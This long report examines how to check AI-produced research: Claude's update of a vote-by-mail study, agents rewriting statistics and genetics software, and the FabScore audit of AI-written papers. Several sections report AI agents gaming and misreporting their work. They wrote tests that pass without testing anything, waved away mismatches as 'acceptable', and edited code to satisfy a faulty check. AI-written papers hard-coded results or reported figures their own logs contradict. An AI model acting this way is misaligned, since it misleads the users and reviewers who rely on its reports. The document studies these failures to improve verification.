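The comparison can go wrong if the counties that switched were already becoming more Democratic. Thompson and colleagues also ran versions that let each county follow its own straight line or curve over time. With data from 1996 to 2018, the estimate was 0.029 without trends, 0.011 with straight lines and 0.007 with curves. They concluded that the policy had no apparent effect on either party's share and raised turnout by about two points. Straus and Hall treat the estimate with curves as the main result.

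### How Claude and Straus updated it

Hall explained his procedure in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*. He gave the old paper and its public data and code to the ordinary chat version of Claude, which he had draft a long set of instructions for Claude Code. The instructions divided the project into modules and required Claude Code to test each one before moving on. Hall did little more than tell it to continue.

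The first module was an agreement test, in which Claude had to reproduce the published results from the original data. All twelve coefficients in the main tables matched, as Hall reports in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* Straus got the same coefficients with different software. This is good evidence that Claude's regression code was right. The test didn't cover the new election data, which Claude had yet to collect. It also started from the original team's finished dataset, so it couldn't have revealed a mistake in how they had built it.

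Straus then gathered election results for 2020 to 2024, the dates counties adopted the policy, and population figures. He took the election results mainly from state election offices and a research dataset at MIT. For Utah races that MIT's data didn't cover, he used news outlets because the state's own file was awkward to work with. He ran the regressions on his data and read Claude's code line by line. This comes close to independent recomputation, although he loosely followed the instructions given to Claude and so shared some of its choices.

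### Nearly all the collected values were right

Claude found the correct first election under the new system for 29 of the 30 California counties that adopted it. Straus found no mistakes in the population data. For the 349 county results that both datasets contain, Claude's vote shares and turnout figures correlated with his at above .999. He attributes the tiny differences to how each of them handled write-in votes and small parties, or counted total votes when a county held several races at once.

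A correlation this high is weaker evidence than it sounds, because correlation measures only whether two sets of values rise and fall together. If the shop manager's script had listed every sale in cents, its figures would have correlated perfectly with the correct ones in dollars. Straus also plotted Claude's values against his own, which would have revealed a difference in scale. But neither the plot nor the correlation can include an election that Claude left out.

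The one wrong date was for Imperial County. Claude counted the county as using the new system in 2024, but its officials didn't vote to adopt it until July 2025. Straus made the same mistake at first. He couldn't find a ready-made table of dates, so he compiled one from the state's website and the counties' long planning documents, and he got Imperial wrong because the website was misleading. He corrected the date only after reading a press release about the vote.

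If Straus had stopped one step earlier, he would have reported that he and Claude agreed on all 30 counties. Two people working separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same confusing source, so their agreement on a doubtful item is stronger evidence when they used different sources.

### The missing elections

Thompson and colleagues used races for president, governor and the U.S. Senate. For Utah and Washington, Claude collected the 2020 and 2024 results for president but not those for governor or Senate. Hall told Grossmann that the instructions had clearly included them. Straus suspects that Claude focused too much on California, the only one of the three states where counties were still switching.

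Straus and Hall list every election that either dataset contains, with the number of counties each dataset has for it. Grouped by state, their coverage table comes to this:

| Elections | Claude's county results | Straus's county results |
|---|---|---|
| California: president 2020 and 2024, governor 2022 | 174 | 174 |
| California: recall vote on the governor, 2021 | 0 | 58 |
| Utah: president 2020 and 2024 | 58 | 58 |
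| Utah: governor 2020 and 2024, Senate 2024 | 0 | 87 |
| Utah: Senate 2022 | 29 | 0 |
| Washington: president 2020 and 2024, Senate 2022 | 117 | 117 |
| Washington: governor 2020 and 2024, Senate 2024 | 0 | 117 |
| New results | 378 | 611 |
| Original results, 1996–2018 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Total | 2,376 | 2,609 |

Claude lacked 262 of Straus's results and had 29 that he left out, so their totals differ by 233.

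Not all 262 were mistakes. The recall accounts for 58, and including it was Straus's own choice. He counted a vote to remove the governor as Republican and a vote to keep him as Democratic. The other 204 come from six ordinary races that belonged in the data. The 29 extra results are from Utah's 2022 Senate race, where Claude counted the independent Evan McMullin as a Democrat. Straus disagreed and dropped the race.

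The omission did little harm because by 2020 every county in Utah and Washington mailed ballots to all voters, so the missing races offered no comparison between counties with the policy and counties without it. The same mistake could have dropped six races in California instead, where the effect on the estimate could have been much larger.

Counting the rows might even have reassured a user. Claude's data has 378 new results, which is exactly the number of counties in the three states (126) multiplied by the number of election years in the update (three). One result per county per election year looks complete to anyone who forgets that some years had two or three races.

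A list of the expected elections would have exposed the gap. The user writes down each state, year and office before opening the dataset, then counts the counties the dataset has for each. The list would have 15 races, not counting the recall. Claude's data covered nine of them, so the user would have seen which six to add without checking individual values. Writing the list does require knowing the original study's rules. For instance, the study left out California's recent Senate races because the state's primary system can put two Democrats against each other in the general election.

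Asking other AI models to review the study was no substitute for the audit. Hall told them to check it carefully but avoided telling them what to look for. When he spoke to Grossmann in February 2026, none of them had found the missing races or the wrong date for Imperial County, though he hadn't tested this exhaustively.

### A different meaning of turnout

Thompson and colleagues calculated turnout by dividing all ballots cast in a county by its number of citizens of voting age. Claude divided only the votes cast for president by the same population. Suppose a county has 100,000 such citizens, 70,000 of them return a ballot, and 1,000 of those leave the presidential race blank. Turnout is 70% by the original definition and 69% by Claude's.

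The specification error's larger consequence was an error of omission for 2022, when there was no presidential race. Claude had that year's vote totals and population figures but never calculated turnout from them. Its turnout analysis gained only 252 county results, two for each of the 126 counties, while Straus's gained 407. Of the 155 that Claude lacked, 97 were from 2022 in California and Washington and 58 were from the recall.

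This affected the turnout estimates more than the missing races affected the vote shares. With a straight-line trend for each county, Claude estimated that the policy raised turnout by 2.0 points, while Straus estimated 1.5. Because Straus made all his corrections at once, his figures don't show how much of the difference came from the definition, the missing year or his decision to include the recall. Herndon and colleagues separated such effects for Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

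Straus's turnout figures don't follow the original definition perfectly either. He used a single 2018–2022 population estimate for all his elections, whereas Thompson and colleagues used the population in the year of each election.

### A change in the law

When Thompson and colleagues did their study, a California county adopted universal mail voting by joining a state programme under the Voter's Choice Act, so they used membership to decide whether a county had the policy. During the pandemic, the state passed a law to send every voter a ballot for the 2020 general election, and a later law made this permanent. Counties outside the programme then also mailed a ballot to every voter, but Claude's data still marked them as not having universal mail voting.

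Straus ran the regressions twice, once with the old definition and once counting every California county as having universal mail voting from 2020 on.

| Estimated effect | Original study | Claude's update | Straus, old definition | Straus, all California counties from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share, no county trends | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Democratic share, straight lines | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
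| Democratic share, curves | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Turnout, no county trends | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Turnout, straight lines | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Turnout, curves | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

Repairing the data took several days of collecting results and correcting dates, and it moved the main estimate from 0.003 to 0.004, a tenth of a percentage point. Changing the definition of one column then moved the estimate to 0.009, another half a point.

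The estimates have standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004, so the first change is well within the statistical uncertainty, while the second is slightly larger than a standard error. Only the 0.009 is statistically significant, and only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Depending on the definition used, a reader might conclude that mail voting gives Democrats almost a percentage point or that it gives them no measurable advantage.

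Straus and Hall call the missing elections Claude's most important error, and their executive summary doesn't mention the change in the law. The definition deserved more attention, given its effect on the main estimate. Hall does discuss it in his interview with Grossmann. He thinks Claude coded the counties correctly by the definition it was given, and that most human research assistants would have done the same. He says an exceptional assistant would have told him that the definition no longer fitted.

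It isn't clear that 0.009 is the better answer. If every California county has the policy from 2020 on, then every county in the three states has it, and the new elections can hardly help measure its effect. Straus points out that this removes the comparison the study depends on.

According to Claremont McKenna College, the Voter's Choice Act combined mailed ballots with countywide vote centres and more places to drop off a ballot. The old definition still allows a comparison between counties, but voters in the other counties also received mailed ballots after 2020, so the newer data mostly measure the effect of the vote centres and extra drop-off places.

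The instructions told Claude to compare the policy's effect up to 2018 with its effect afterwards, which could have drawn attention to the problem, but Claude never did. When Straus made the comparison, the estimated rise in turnout fell from 2.3 points to 0.1 with straight-line county trends, from 2.3 to 0.5 with curved ones, and from 2.6 to 1.3 with no county trends. This is roughly as expected if joining the programme no longer changed who received a ballot. The pandemic may also have contributed, but a drop this large should make a researcher ask what had happened in California.

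### What random checks would have found

If Hall had randomly drawn 50 of Claude's 378 new county results and looked up the votes, population and adoption date for each, almost everything would have matched. He would have had good reason to believe, correctly, that Claude copied numbers accurately.

The six missing races could not have appeared in the sample. The turnout figures would have matched if he had divided the same presidential votes by the same population as Claude did. The adoption dates would also have matched, because the state's records show when each county joined the programme. But those dates don't show whether joining still meant the same thing as in 2018, which depends on the law.

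Imperial County's mistake affected one of the 378 results, the one for 2024. A sample of 50 would have had a 13% chance of including it. Even if it had, Hall might well have looked up the date on the same website that misled Straus and recorded a match.

The sample would probably have raised one useful question, which is whether McMullin belonged in the Democratic column. Utah's 2022 Senate race supplied 29 of the 378 results, so 50 random draws would almost certainly include at least one of them, and anyone who looked up that race would see that he wasn't a Democrat. Although Claude's treatment of McMullin was a choice about definitions, a checker could notice it in individual rows. A checker using the same definitions as Claude wouldn't notice the choices about turnout and California's law that way.

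Recomputing random values therefore works best for a kind of error that Claude hardly made. Hall could have found the missing races by checking the data against the list of expected elections. To find the other problems, he would have had to compare Claude's definition of turnout with the one in his own paper and find out whether California's election law had changed since 2018.

### The new analyses

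The instructions also asked for analyses that the 2020 paper didn't contain, and Straus and Hall consider these the weakest part of Claude's work. Claude grouped the California counties by the year they joined the programme and estimated an effect for each group. It used only presidential elections for the vote share. It also left out the county trends from this point on, although including them had reduced the estimated effect on the Democratic share from 2.4 points to 0.3 in its main results.

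Another table contained many different tests with no clear explanation of what each one was. The instructions had suggested leaving out 2020, the pandemic election, to see whether the results held, but Claude left out 2024 instead.

The most confusing part was an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each election before and after a county switches. Claude's text described an analysis restricted to California counties that eventually joined the programme. But its code included counties that never joined, and its comments showed that this was deliberate. Straus couldn't tell exactly what Claude had done without more work. Finding the mismatch required comparing the text with the code, because the finished paper gave no hint of it and rerunning the code would have reproduced the same figures.

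How bad these analyses were is partly a matter of taste. Straus had no published result to compare them with, so he had to judge them by what he would have done himself. He and Hall describe the errors as significantly more severe than those in the update, but also say the analyses may contain no glaring errors and are within the norm for political science papers. Hall told Grossmann he would have sent a graduate student back to redo them.

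Claude also kept poor records of where its data came from, which Straus and Hall attribute partly to the instructions. Hall's own accounts of the sources disagree. In his later essay, he writes that Claude took its county results from the three states' election offices, but Straus found that the presidential results came from a collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the 2022 Senate results from MIT. Claude had no other results for Utah and Washington.

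### How far to trust the audit

Hall commissioned the AI-written paper and co-wrote both the original 2020 paper and the assessment. Free Systems describes Straus as having had no prior involvement in the project, but he is connected to Hall through two of his advisers. Straus's UCLA page, *Graham Straus*, names Julia Payson and Dan Thompson, the first author of the 2020 paper, among his advisers, and Hall's website, *Andrew Hall*, lists both as former students of Hall's. These ties don't mean that Straus went easy on Claude, and he reported plenty that was wrong. But an auditor with no connection to the original team might have questioned more of the choices that Straus adopted from it.

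Straus's dataset is a careful second attempt at the same work, but some of its contents reflect his own choices. He and Hall write that they found no mistakes in certain parts "at present" and promise updates if they find more. Hall mentions no correction in his later accounts. In June 2026 he told Gilson that Claude "made some mistakes, but overall did quite a good job" (*A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, 2026).

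The task was also relatively easy. Claude had the old paper, its code and its data, and the new figures were public and well organised. Hall calls it a best case. Claude did the task only once, and a second run with the same instructions might have collected every race or missed different ones. Estimating an error rate requires larger tests of AI reproduction that cover many papers.

Hall's shorter summaries leave out much of what a cautious user would want to know. In his later essay, he gives the correlation as above .99 and says only that Straus "found some mistakes". Readers would learn that Claude copied election results accurately, but not that it skipped six of the 15 races it should have collected.

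## A statistics package rewritten by coding agents

Hall learned what Claude had missed only because Straus redid the study. Someone who has an AI rewrite an existing program can check the work more easily, because the old program gives an answer to compare against for any input. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI released in July 2026, describes eight projects in which people used coding agents on scientific software. In one, Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had agents rewrite bayesm, a package of Bayesian statistical models that marketing researchers use.

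The original package dates from 2005 and is written in a mix of R and C++. GPT-5.2 rewrote it in Rust, a language suited to fast programs. Bai and Ho told the model to check its results against the original and then mostly typed "continue", spending less than five hours on the work. The rewrite passed its tests for agreement with the original. They then had agents add two extensions, and neither was correct at first.

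### What a sampler produces

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the plausible values of an unknown quantity before anyone sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the updated distribution. In a survey about cameras, one unknown might be how strongly a higher price puts buyers off.

For most models, nobody can calculate the posterior directly, so a program called a sampler generates thousands of values from it, known as draws. Their average estimates the posterior mean, and their spread shows how uncertain the answer is.

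Two correct samplers that use different random numbers give slightly different averages, just as two people who each roll a fair die 100 times will rarely get the same average. The typical error in an average is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent draws. With 400 independent draws, the error is 0.05 standard deviations, and two such averages typically differ by about 0.07. Successive draws also tend to resemble each other, so a long run may contain much less information than the same number of independent draws. In one of Bai and Ho's tests, 8,000 draws were equivalent to only 569 independent ones for the parameter most affected.

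### Agreement on averages

Because the draws can't match, Bai and Ho compared population means, such as the average effect of price across all respondents. They divided the difference between the two programs' estimates by the posterior standard deviation and counted anything above 0.25 as a failure. If the original's estimate was −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the rewrite's estimate would have to fall between −2.1 and −1.9.

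The main test used a survey in which 332 people each made 16 choices among five alternatives.

| Draws | Processor threads | Largest gap (standard deviations) | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.177 | 2.3 times |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.043 | 4.4 times |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.237 | 2.7 times |
| 200,000 | 8 | 0.049 | 9.5 times |

All four runs passed, as did tests of four other functions. But 0.237 is close to the limit, and the largest single-thread gap grew when the number of draws doubled. Chance differences should shrink as runs get longer. The growth could still be due to chance, and repeating the comparison with several sets of random numbers would help settle this.

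The criterion also covers only averages. A sampler that reported half the correct uncertainty could pass it.

### A fault that only some data exposed

One extension added two more samplers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a variant called the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). Both move through the possible values in steps, and they work best with large steps for parameters with wide posteriors and small steps for those with narrow ones. The agents' code should have set each parameter's step scale from its variance, but it used one divided by the variance. Two parameters with variances of 4 and 0.25 would therefore get scales of 0.25 and 4, giving the smaller steps to the parameter with the wider posterior.

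Despite this fault, both samplers passed the agreement test on two models of consumer choice. The largest gap was 0.095, and the usual diagnostics showed nothing wrong. All the parameters in these models had posteriors of about the same width, so every scale was wrong by roughly the same factor. The samplers' automatic adjustment of the overall step size compensated for this.

The fault showed up in a model of counts, where one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others'. That parameter barely moved during the run, while the others jumped from one side of their range to the other. Neither sampler converged, so their draws did not reliably represent the posterior. For two parameters, HMC's estimated effective sample size, the equivalent number of independent draws, was about 3.6 times the actual number of draws. The jumping inflated this estimate, which a hurried user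 might mistake for a sign of efficiency.

Like the consumer-choice models, Bootstrap's table of cats was a weak test because the faulty code and the correct code gave much the same answer on it.

### A correlation of 0.991

The other extension was a rewrite of bayesm.HART, a package that uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from their characteristics. Bai and Ho tested the rewrite on the original package's example, bank data with 946 respondents and 14 coefficients per respondent. The rewrite's 13,244 predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. The estimated difference between two groups of respondents was 1.91 with the rewrite, compared with 2.10 with the original and 0.11 with a model without trees.

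However, when Bai and Ho averaged each coefficient over all respondents, 11 of the 14 averages differed from the original's by more than 0.25 standard deviations. The average for the Out_State coefficient was too low by 1.20. The count of 11 depends partly on chance, since it changed when they reran the program with different random numbers.

Both results can hold because the correlation mostly reflects large differences between one coefficient and another. In this invented example, there are two coefficients and three respondents:

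| | Original's predictions | Rewrite's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient A | 9, 10, 11 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Coefficient B | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

The correlation across all six pairs is 0.999 because A is far above B in both programs, even though every prediction is off by 1. If the posterior standard deviation is also 1, both averages are off by four times the tolerance.

The cause in HART was "shrinkage", which pulls the trees' effects towards zero so that the model doesn't fit noise. The original adapts the strength of this pull to the scale of each coefficient, while the agents used one fixed number for all of them. When Bai and Ho tried a stronger pull, the default and a weaker pull, the agents' version explained 6%, 15% and 27% of the variation in Out_State between respondents, compared with 21% for the original. Someone could therefore have tuned the fixed number until this percentage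 matched the original's, although no single number suits all 14 coefficients.

A second HART fault affected only speed. The program rebuilt a large matrix at every step and took 3.6 times as long as the original, which anyone could find by timing both. After corrections, it was 2.6 times as fast as the original. Bai and Ho also showed that the fixed number no longer affects the results, but their before-and-after table doesn't include a new count of coefficients outside the tolerance.

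### Simulation-based calibration

NUTS also had a fault in how it built its path through the possible values. This fault distorted a covariance parameter, which describes how much people's preferences vary or how they go together, whereas the agreement tests compared population means. The same run might have given a good answer to a user interested in average price sensitivity and misled one interested in how customers differ.

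Bai and Ho found the fault with simulation-based calibration, which extends the simple known-answer test, where the checker picks a true value, simulates data from it, and sees whether the sampler recovers the value. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues developed the method from earlier work in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018).

One such test can mislead. In an example from Talts and colleagues, the true value is 0 and the simulated measurement happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty program that uses variances of 10 instead of 1 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the truth less than half a standard deviation away. The faulty program looks better. (Talts and colleagues print the standard deviations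 as 0.5 and 5, which are actually the variances, but their point survives the correction.)

Simulation-based calibration repeats the test many times with different true values:

1. Draw a true value at random from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the model, using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Count how many of its draws are below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat hundreds of times and check whether all ranks occur about equally often.

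Suppose the unknown is the most a shopper would pay for a camera, and the prior makes every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely. The only data point is whether the shopper buys the camera at $50. In one round, the true amount is $58, so the shopper buys. The posterior then makes every amount from $50 to $100 equally likely. The sampler produces three draws, $54, $71 and $90. One is below $58, so the true amount's rank is 1.

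If the sampler is correct, the true amount and the three draws all come from the same distribution. The true amount is then equally likely to have any rank from 0 (lowest of the four) to 3 (highest), so each rank should occur 25% of the time. The table compares this with three faulty samplers. It lists the range of draws for a shopper who buys, and each faulty sampler has the corresponding fault for a shopper who doesn't.

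| Sampler | Range of draws | Average draw | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $50 to $100 | $75 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Too narrow | $62.50 to $87.50 | $75 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Too high | $75 to $100 | $87.50 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Ignores the purchase | $0 to $100 | $50 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

For the narrow sampler, the true amount is below $62.50 a quarter of the time, which always gives rank 0, and above $87.50 another quarter, which always gives rank 3. The remaining half divides evenly among the four ranks. An agreement test on averages would miss this fault, because the sampler's average of $75 is correct. The distribution of ranks reveals both the fault and its kind. Too many ranks at both ends mean that the sampler understates the uncertainty, while a tilt means that its draws are too high or too low.

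The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a downward-sloping histogram of the covariance ranks from the NUTS sampler, which suggests that the draws were too high. After the agents' code was fixed, the ranks were about even. Bai and Ho then ran 500 to 1,000 rounds for each model and found no clear departure from even ranks in any corrected sampler.

An agreement test might also have caught this fault if it had included the covariance parameter, since the rewrite's standard sampler could have served as the reference. But calibration needs no reference program and can detect smaller biases. A sampler whose draws were consistently 0.2 standard deviations too high would pass the agreement test's 0.25 criterion. In calibration, assuming a bell-shaped posterior, the true value would rank on average about 44% of the way up the draws instead of 50%. Over 1,000 rounds,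 that difference is about six times the typical chance variation in the average rank.

### Faults that calibration can miss

The last sampler in the table passes calibration even though it ignores the data, because both the true amounts and the draws cover the range from $0 to $100. An agreement test would catch it, since its average is $50 instead of $75. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, explain that earlier forms of the method could never detect this fault.

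Their remedy is to rank a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood (the probability of the observed data for a given parameter value). In the camera example, the likelihood is 1 for amounts that fit the shopper's decision and 0 for the rest. It is always 1 for the true amount, but 0 for half of this sampler's draws. With ties broken at random, the true amount would rank highest 47% of the time instead of 25%.

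Calibration also tests only whether the simulator, the model's code and the sampler are consistent with one another, as Modrák and colleagues point out. If an agent misunderstands the model and writes the same misunderstanding into the simulator, the ranks will still be even. Calibration could have missed the HART shrinkage fault for this reason. The rewrite implemented a different model from the original, and a simulator with the same fixed number would have matched it. Comparing the rewrite with the original package exposed this specification error because someone else had written the original.

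A histogram of ranks can also look flat when there is a small fault, so a flat histogram, like a run of clean spot checks, only limits how large a fault is likely to be. Talts and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, and every bar was within the expected range, but a cumulative plot of the same ranks showed slightly too many low ones. Bai and Ho's final histograms pool the parameters they checked for each sampler, so a tilt in one parameter's ranks could cancel an opposite tilt in another's.

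The method can also raise false alarms. If successive draws resemble each other, ranks pile up at the ends even when the sampler is correct, so users have to discard some draws before counting, for example by keeping only every tenth one.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can also miss a sampler that works on most simulated datasets but fails on the user's own, because the check averages over the prior. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a version that tests the sampler conditional on the user's observed data.

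The main practical obstacle is computing time. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) places the single known-answer test and full calibration at opposite ends of a spectrum because calibration requires fitting the model repeatedly. On one thread, Bai and Ho's rewrite took 63 seconds to make 100,000 draws for the camera survey. A thousand fits of that length would take almost 18 hours, though computers can run them in parallel and many models need far fewer draws. Talts and colleagues note that even a few rounds can catch gross errors.

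### The remaining 0.2% in a genetics program

Another project in the field report relied mainly on agreement with an old program, STAR, which finds where short pieces of RNA sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but active maintenance seems to have stopped. Researchers used Claude Code to rewrite its more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust, as rustar-aligner.

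They ran both programs on 10,000 yeast reads and compared five fields, including the position in the genome and a confidence score for that position. Agreement was 99.815% when the programs used reads from one end of each RNA fragment and 99.883% when they used both ends. Neither program placed a read in the genome that the other failed to place.

These percentages leave out ties, in which a read fits several places equally well and the two programs pick different ones as the main result. Raw agreement on position in the single-end test was 96.5%, according to *STAR compatibility*, a page from scverse, the group that maintains the rewrite. The group classed 299 of the 313 disagreements as ties. The Decoder reported the higher figures without mentioning that they exclude ties.

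Many of the excluded ties were probably differences that the programmers could remove. Excluding ties is reasonable if they are unavoidable, and scverse attributed them largely to the programs' different random-number generators. But *STAR 2.5.3a 2017/03/17* (2017), a change log for the original program, describes random ordering as an option. A later copy of scverse's *Migrating from STAR* states that the default setting uses no random numbers and that the rewrite now picks the same main result as STAR.

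The paired-end figure doesn't quite agree with its underlying counts either. The compatibility page gives 16,284 matches out of 16,306, which is 99.865%, not 99.883%. The same page lists 99.865% for an earlier stage of the project, so the counts may be out of date.

Some of the remaining disagreements are harmless or even improvements. In four cases, rustar-aligner found a better-scoring position than STAR did, and the group kept the difference. But a percentage can't show whether the disagreements are spread across many genes or concentrated in a few. The single-end test left 16 mismatches among 8,627 reads. At that rate, an experiment with 50 million reads would have about 93,000. They would hardly matter if they were spread over thousands of genes, but if most came from one gene, they could change a conclusion about it. Yeast is also a fairly easy test, because few of its genes contain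 introns, the stretches that cells cut out of RNA and that a program like STAR has to bridge.

The larger problem was in fields that the comparison didn't include. When the researchers tried rustar-aligner in a full analysis pipeline, they found that it counted unmapped reads in the wrong categories. It also added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average quality, and dropped information that another program needed to estimate gene activity. Ten thousand comparisons of five other fields could not expose the quality error, but comparing every field of a single read with STAR's output probably would have.

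Disagreements between the programs also helped locate bugs. At about 90% agreement, the agents got stuck because several bugs overlapped. Fixing one made the total score worse, so the agents undid the fix. The researchers had the agents follow individual reads through both programs until the results diverged, which made it possible to separate the bugs. One recurring mistake was a "greater than or equal to" sign where STAR has "greater than", which makes a difference only when two values are equal.

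### Agents as judges of their own work

Contributors to seven of the eight projects did not rely on agents to decide when the work was correct. Philip Ewels, who had agents combine 15 quality-control tools into one program, found that the agents usually noticed when their output differed from the original, but then called the difference "acceptable" or "scientifically valid" and moved on. James Ferguson read the code in a data-compression project and found that agents had written tests that passed but didn't test anything useful. In his plotting project, agents approved charts with overlapping labels or a wrong axis, so he examined more than 900 test plots by eye.

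OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the report of the same title, likewise notes that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The checks could also be wrong. In a project that inserted known mutations into DNA data, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agent changed the program when it should have changed the check.

The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing. Ho asked GPT-5.2 to make it faster and gave essentially no further help. The agent built its own test cases and accepted a change only if the output matched the original's byte for byte. Two rounds of changes, the second with GPT-5.6, cut the running time by 31%. An agent has much less room to excuse a difference when the outputs must match exactly, but the check still covers only the inputs it tried. This check would not work for the bayesm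 samplers, because correct versions produce different draws.

All of these accounts come from the people who did the projects. Li and colleagues checked them for internal consistency and looked at some of the public code, but did not reproduce every benchmark or validate every result. They collected the cases after the work was done and don't present them as a representative sample. Ho works at OpenAI, which sells Codex, the coding agent used for bayesm. The detailed account of the faults makes the bayesm case more believable, though it includes only the faults that Bai and Ho found.

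## Reported figures that do not match their source

The people who had agents rewrite bayesm and STAR could compare each new output with the original program's output. Most figures in a finished paper or report have no second version, but each should have a source, such as a log file, a dataset or a contract. To trace a figure, a checker looks at whether that source gives the same value for the same quantity.

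### FabScore

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, had a coding agent trace almost 7,000 results in 144 AI-written papers. The agent gets a paper and the code that came with it, and works in four steps:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, and every figure. Each entry is a claim, such as "Table 1, Baseline, KL Divergence: 0.354". Settings, such as the number of training rounds, don't count.
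2. It reads the paper, the code and any saved logs, and looks for contradictions. This settles some claims without running anything.
3. It runs the experiments behind the claims that are still open.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When the agent gives it | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
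| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number is different | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent finds no code for the claim | 28.8%, with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Some code or records exist but don't settle the matter | |

Chen and colleagues call the last two verdicts "unverifiable". They use "fabrication" for any mismatch, whether the system copied a number from the wrong run or invented one, so the word doesn't imply that the system meant to deceive.

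One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of test episodes that reached the goal, but its script never counted any episodes and instead added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Hard-coded or simulated values like these account for 44.6% of the experiment fabrications. Another paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in its own results file was 2.2 points. Like this one, 85.9% of result fabrications conflicted with saved logs or other stored files, so a reader with the files could have found them without running any code.

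The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
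| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones, but the agent could settle less than a third of their claims, and 37% of the claims it settled were fabricated. FARS, the newest system, did far better than the rest, so the overall rate of 21.2% is a poor guide to current systems.

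Six AI researchers reviewed the fabrications the agent had flagged in 30 of the papers. Two reviewers judged each one and then agreed on a verdict. With Claude Code as the agent, they confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%) and agreed with the type it had assigned to 119 of those 142. With OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337 (80.1%). The reviewers could see the agent's verdict and explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree.

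Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full set because it raised few false alarms. But the reviewers didn't search for fabrications it had missed. Codex's confirmed total for the same 30 papers implies that Claude Code missed at least 128, unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently. The true rate of fabrication may therefore be well above 21.2%.

Readers who see only the text will miss most of these faults. AI reviewers at Agents4Science had raised concerns about 13.8% of the fabrications that the agent found in its papers. They usually objected because the paper contradicted itself.

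### Three claims per paper or all of them

The average paper in this collection has 48 claims, and few readers would trace them all. The agent found no fabricated claims in 75 of the 144 papers and an average of 21 in each of the other 69. If the fabricated claims were instead spread evenly over all the papers, a reader who traced three random claims in one paper would find at least one fabricated claim 51% of the time.

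The published rates allow a rough estimate, for each source, of the chance that a few checks will expose a bad paper:

| Source | Fabricated share of claims in affected papers | Chance of finding one in 3 random claims | In 10 random claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Agent | nearly all | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 66% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| AI Scientist | 32% | 69% | 98% |
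| Agents4Science, accepted | 20% | 48% | 89% |
| FARS | 4% | 12% | 34% |

These estimates assume that affected papers have as many claims as other papers from the same source and that the checker recognizes every fabrication. The share also varies from paper to paper, so the real chances are probably somewhat lower.

Three checks are enough to expose most of the bad papers from MLR-Agent, but they would usually miss the fabrications in an affected FARS paper, which has about two among 45 claims. A reader would have to trace 35 of those claims for a 95% chance of finding a fabricated one. Sampling works worst on the systems that make the fewest errors, though those systems also leave fewer errors to find.

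One script with hard-coded values can invalidate a whole table, so a reader with time to check three claims should take them from three different tables. If the first claim leads to such a script, the reader can check every other number it produced by reading it. Someone who wants to reuse a particular figure should trace that figure, whatever the error rate in the rest of the paper.

About two out of three randomly chosen claims in the accepted conference papers would lead a reader to missing or inadequate code, so the reader often couldn't check the reported number. This is a reason not to trust the number yet, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

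### Right number, wrong run

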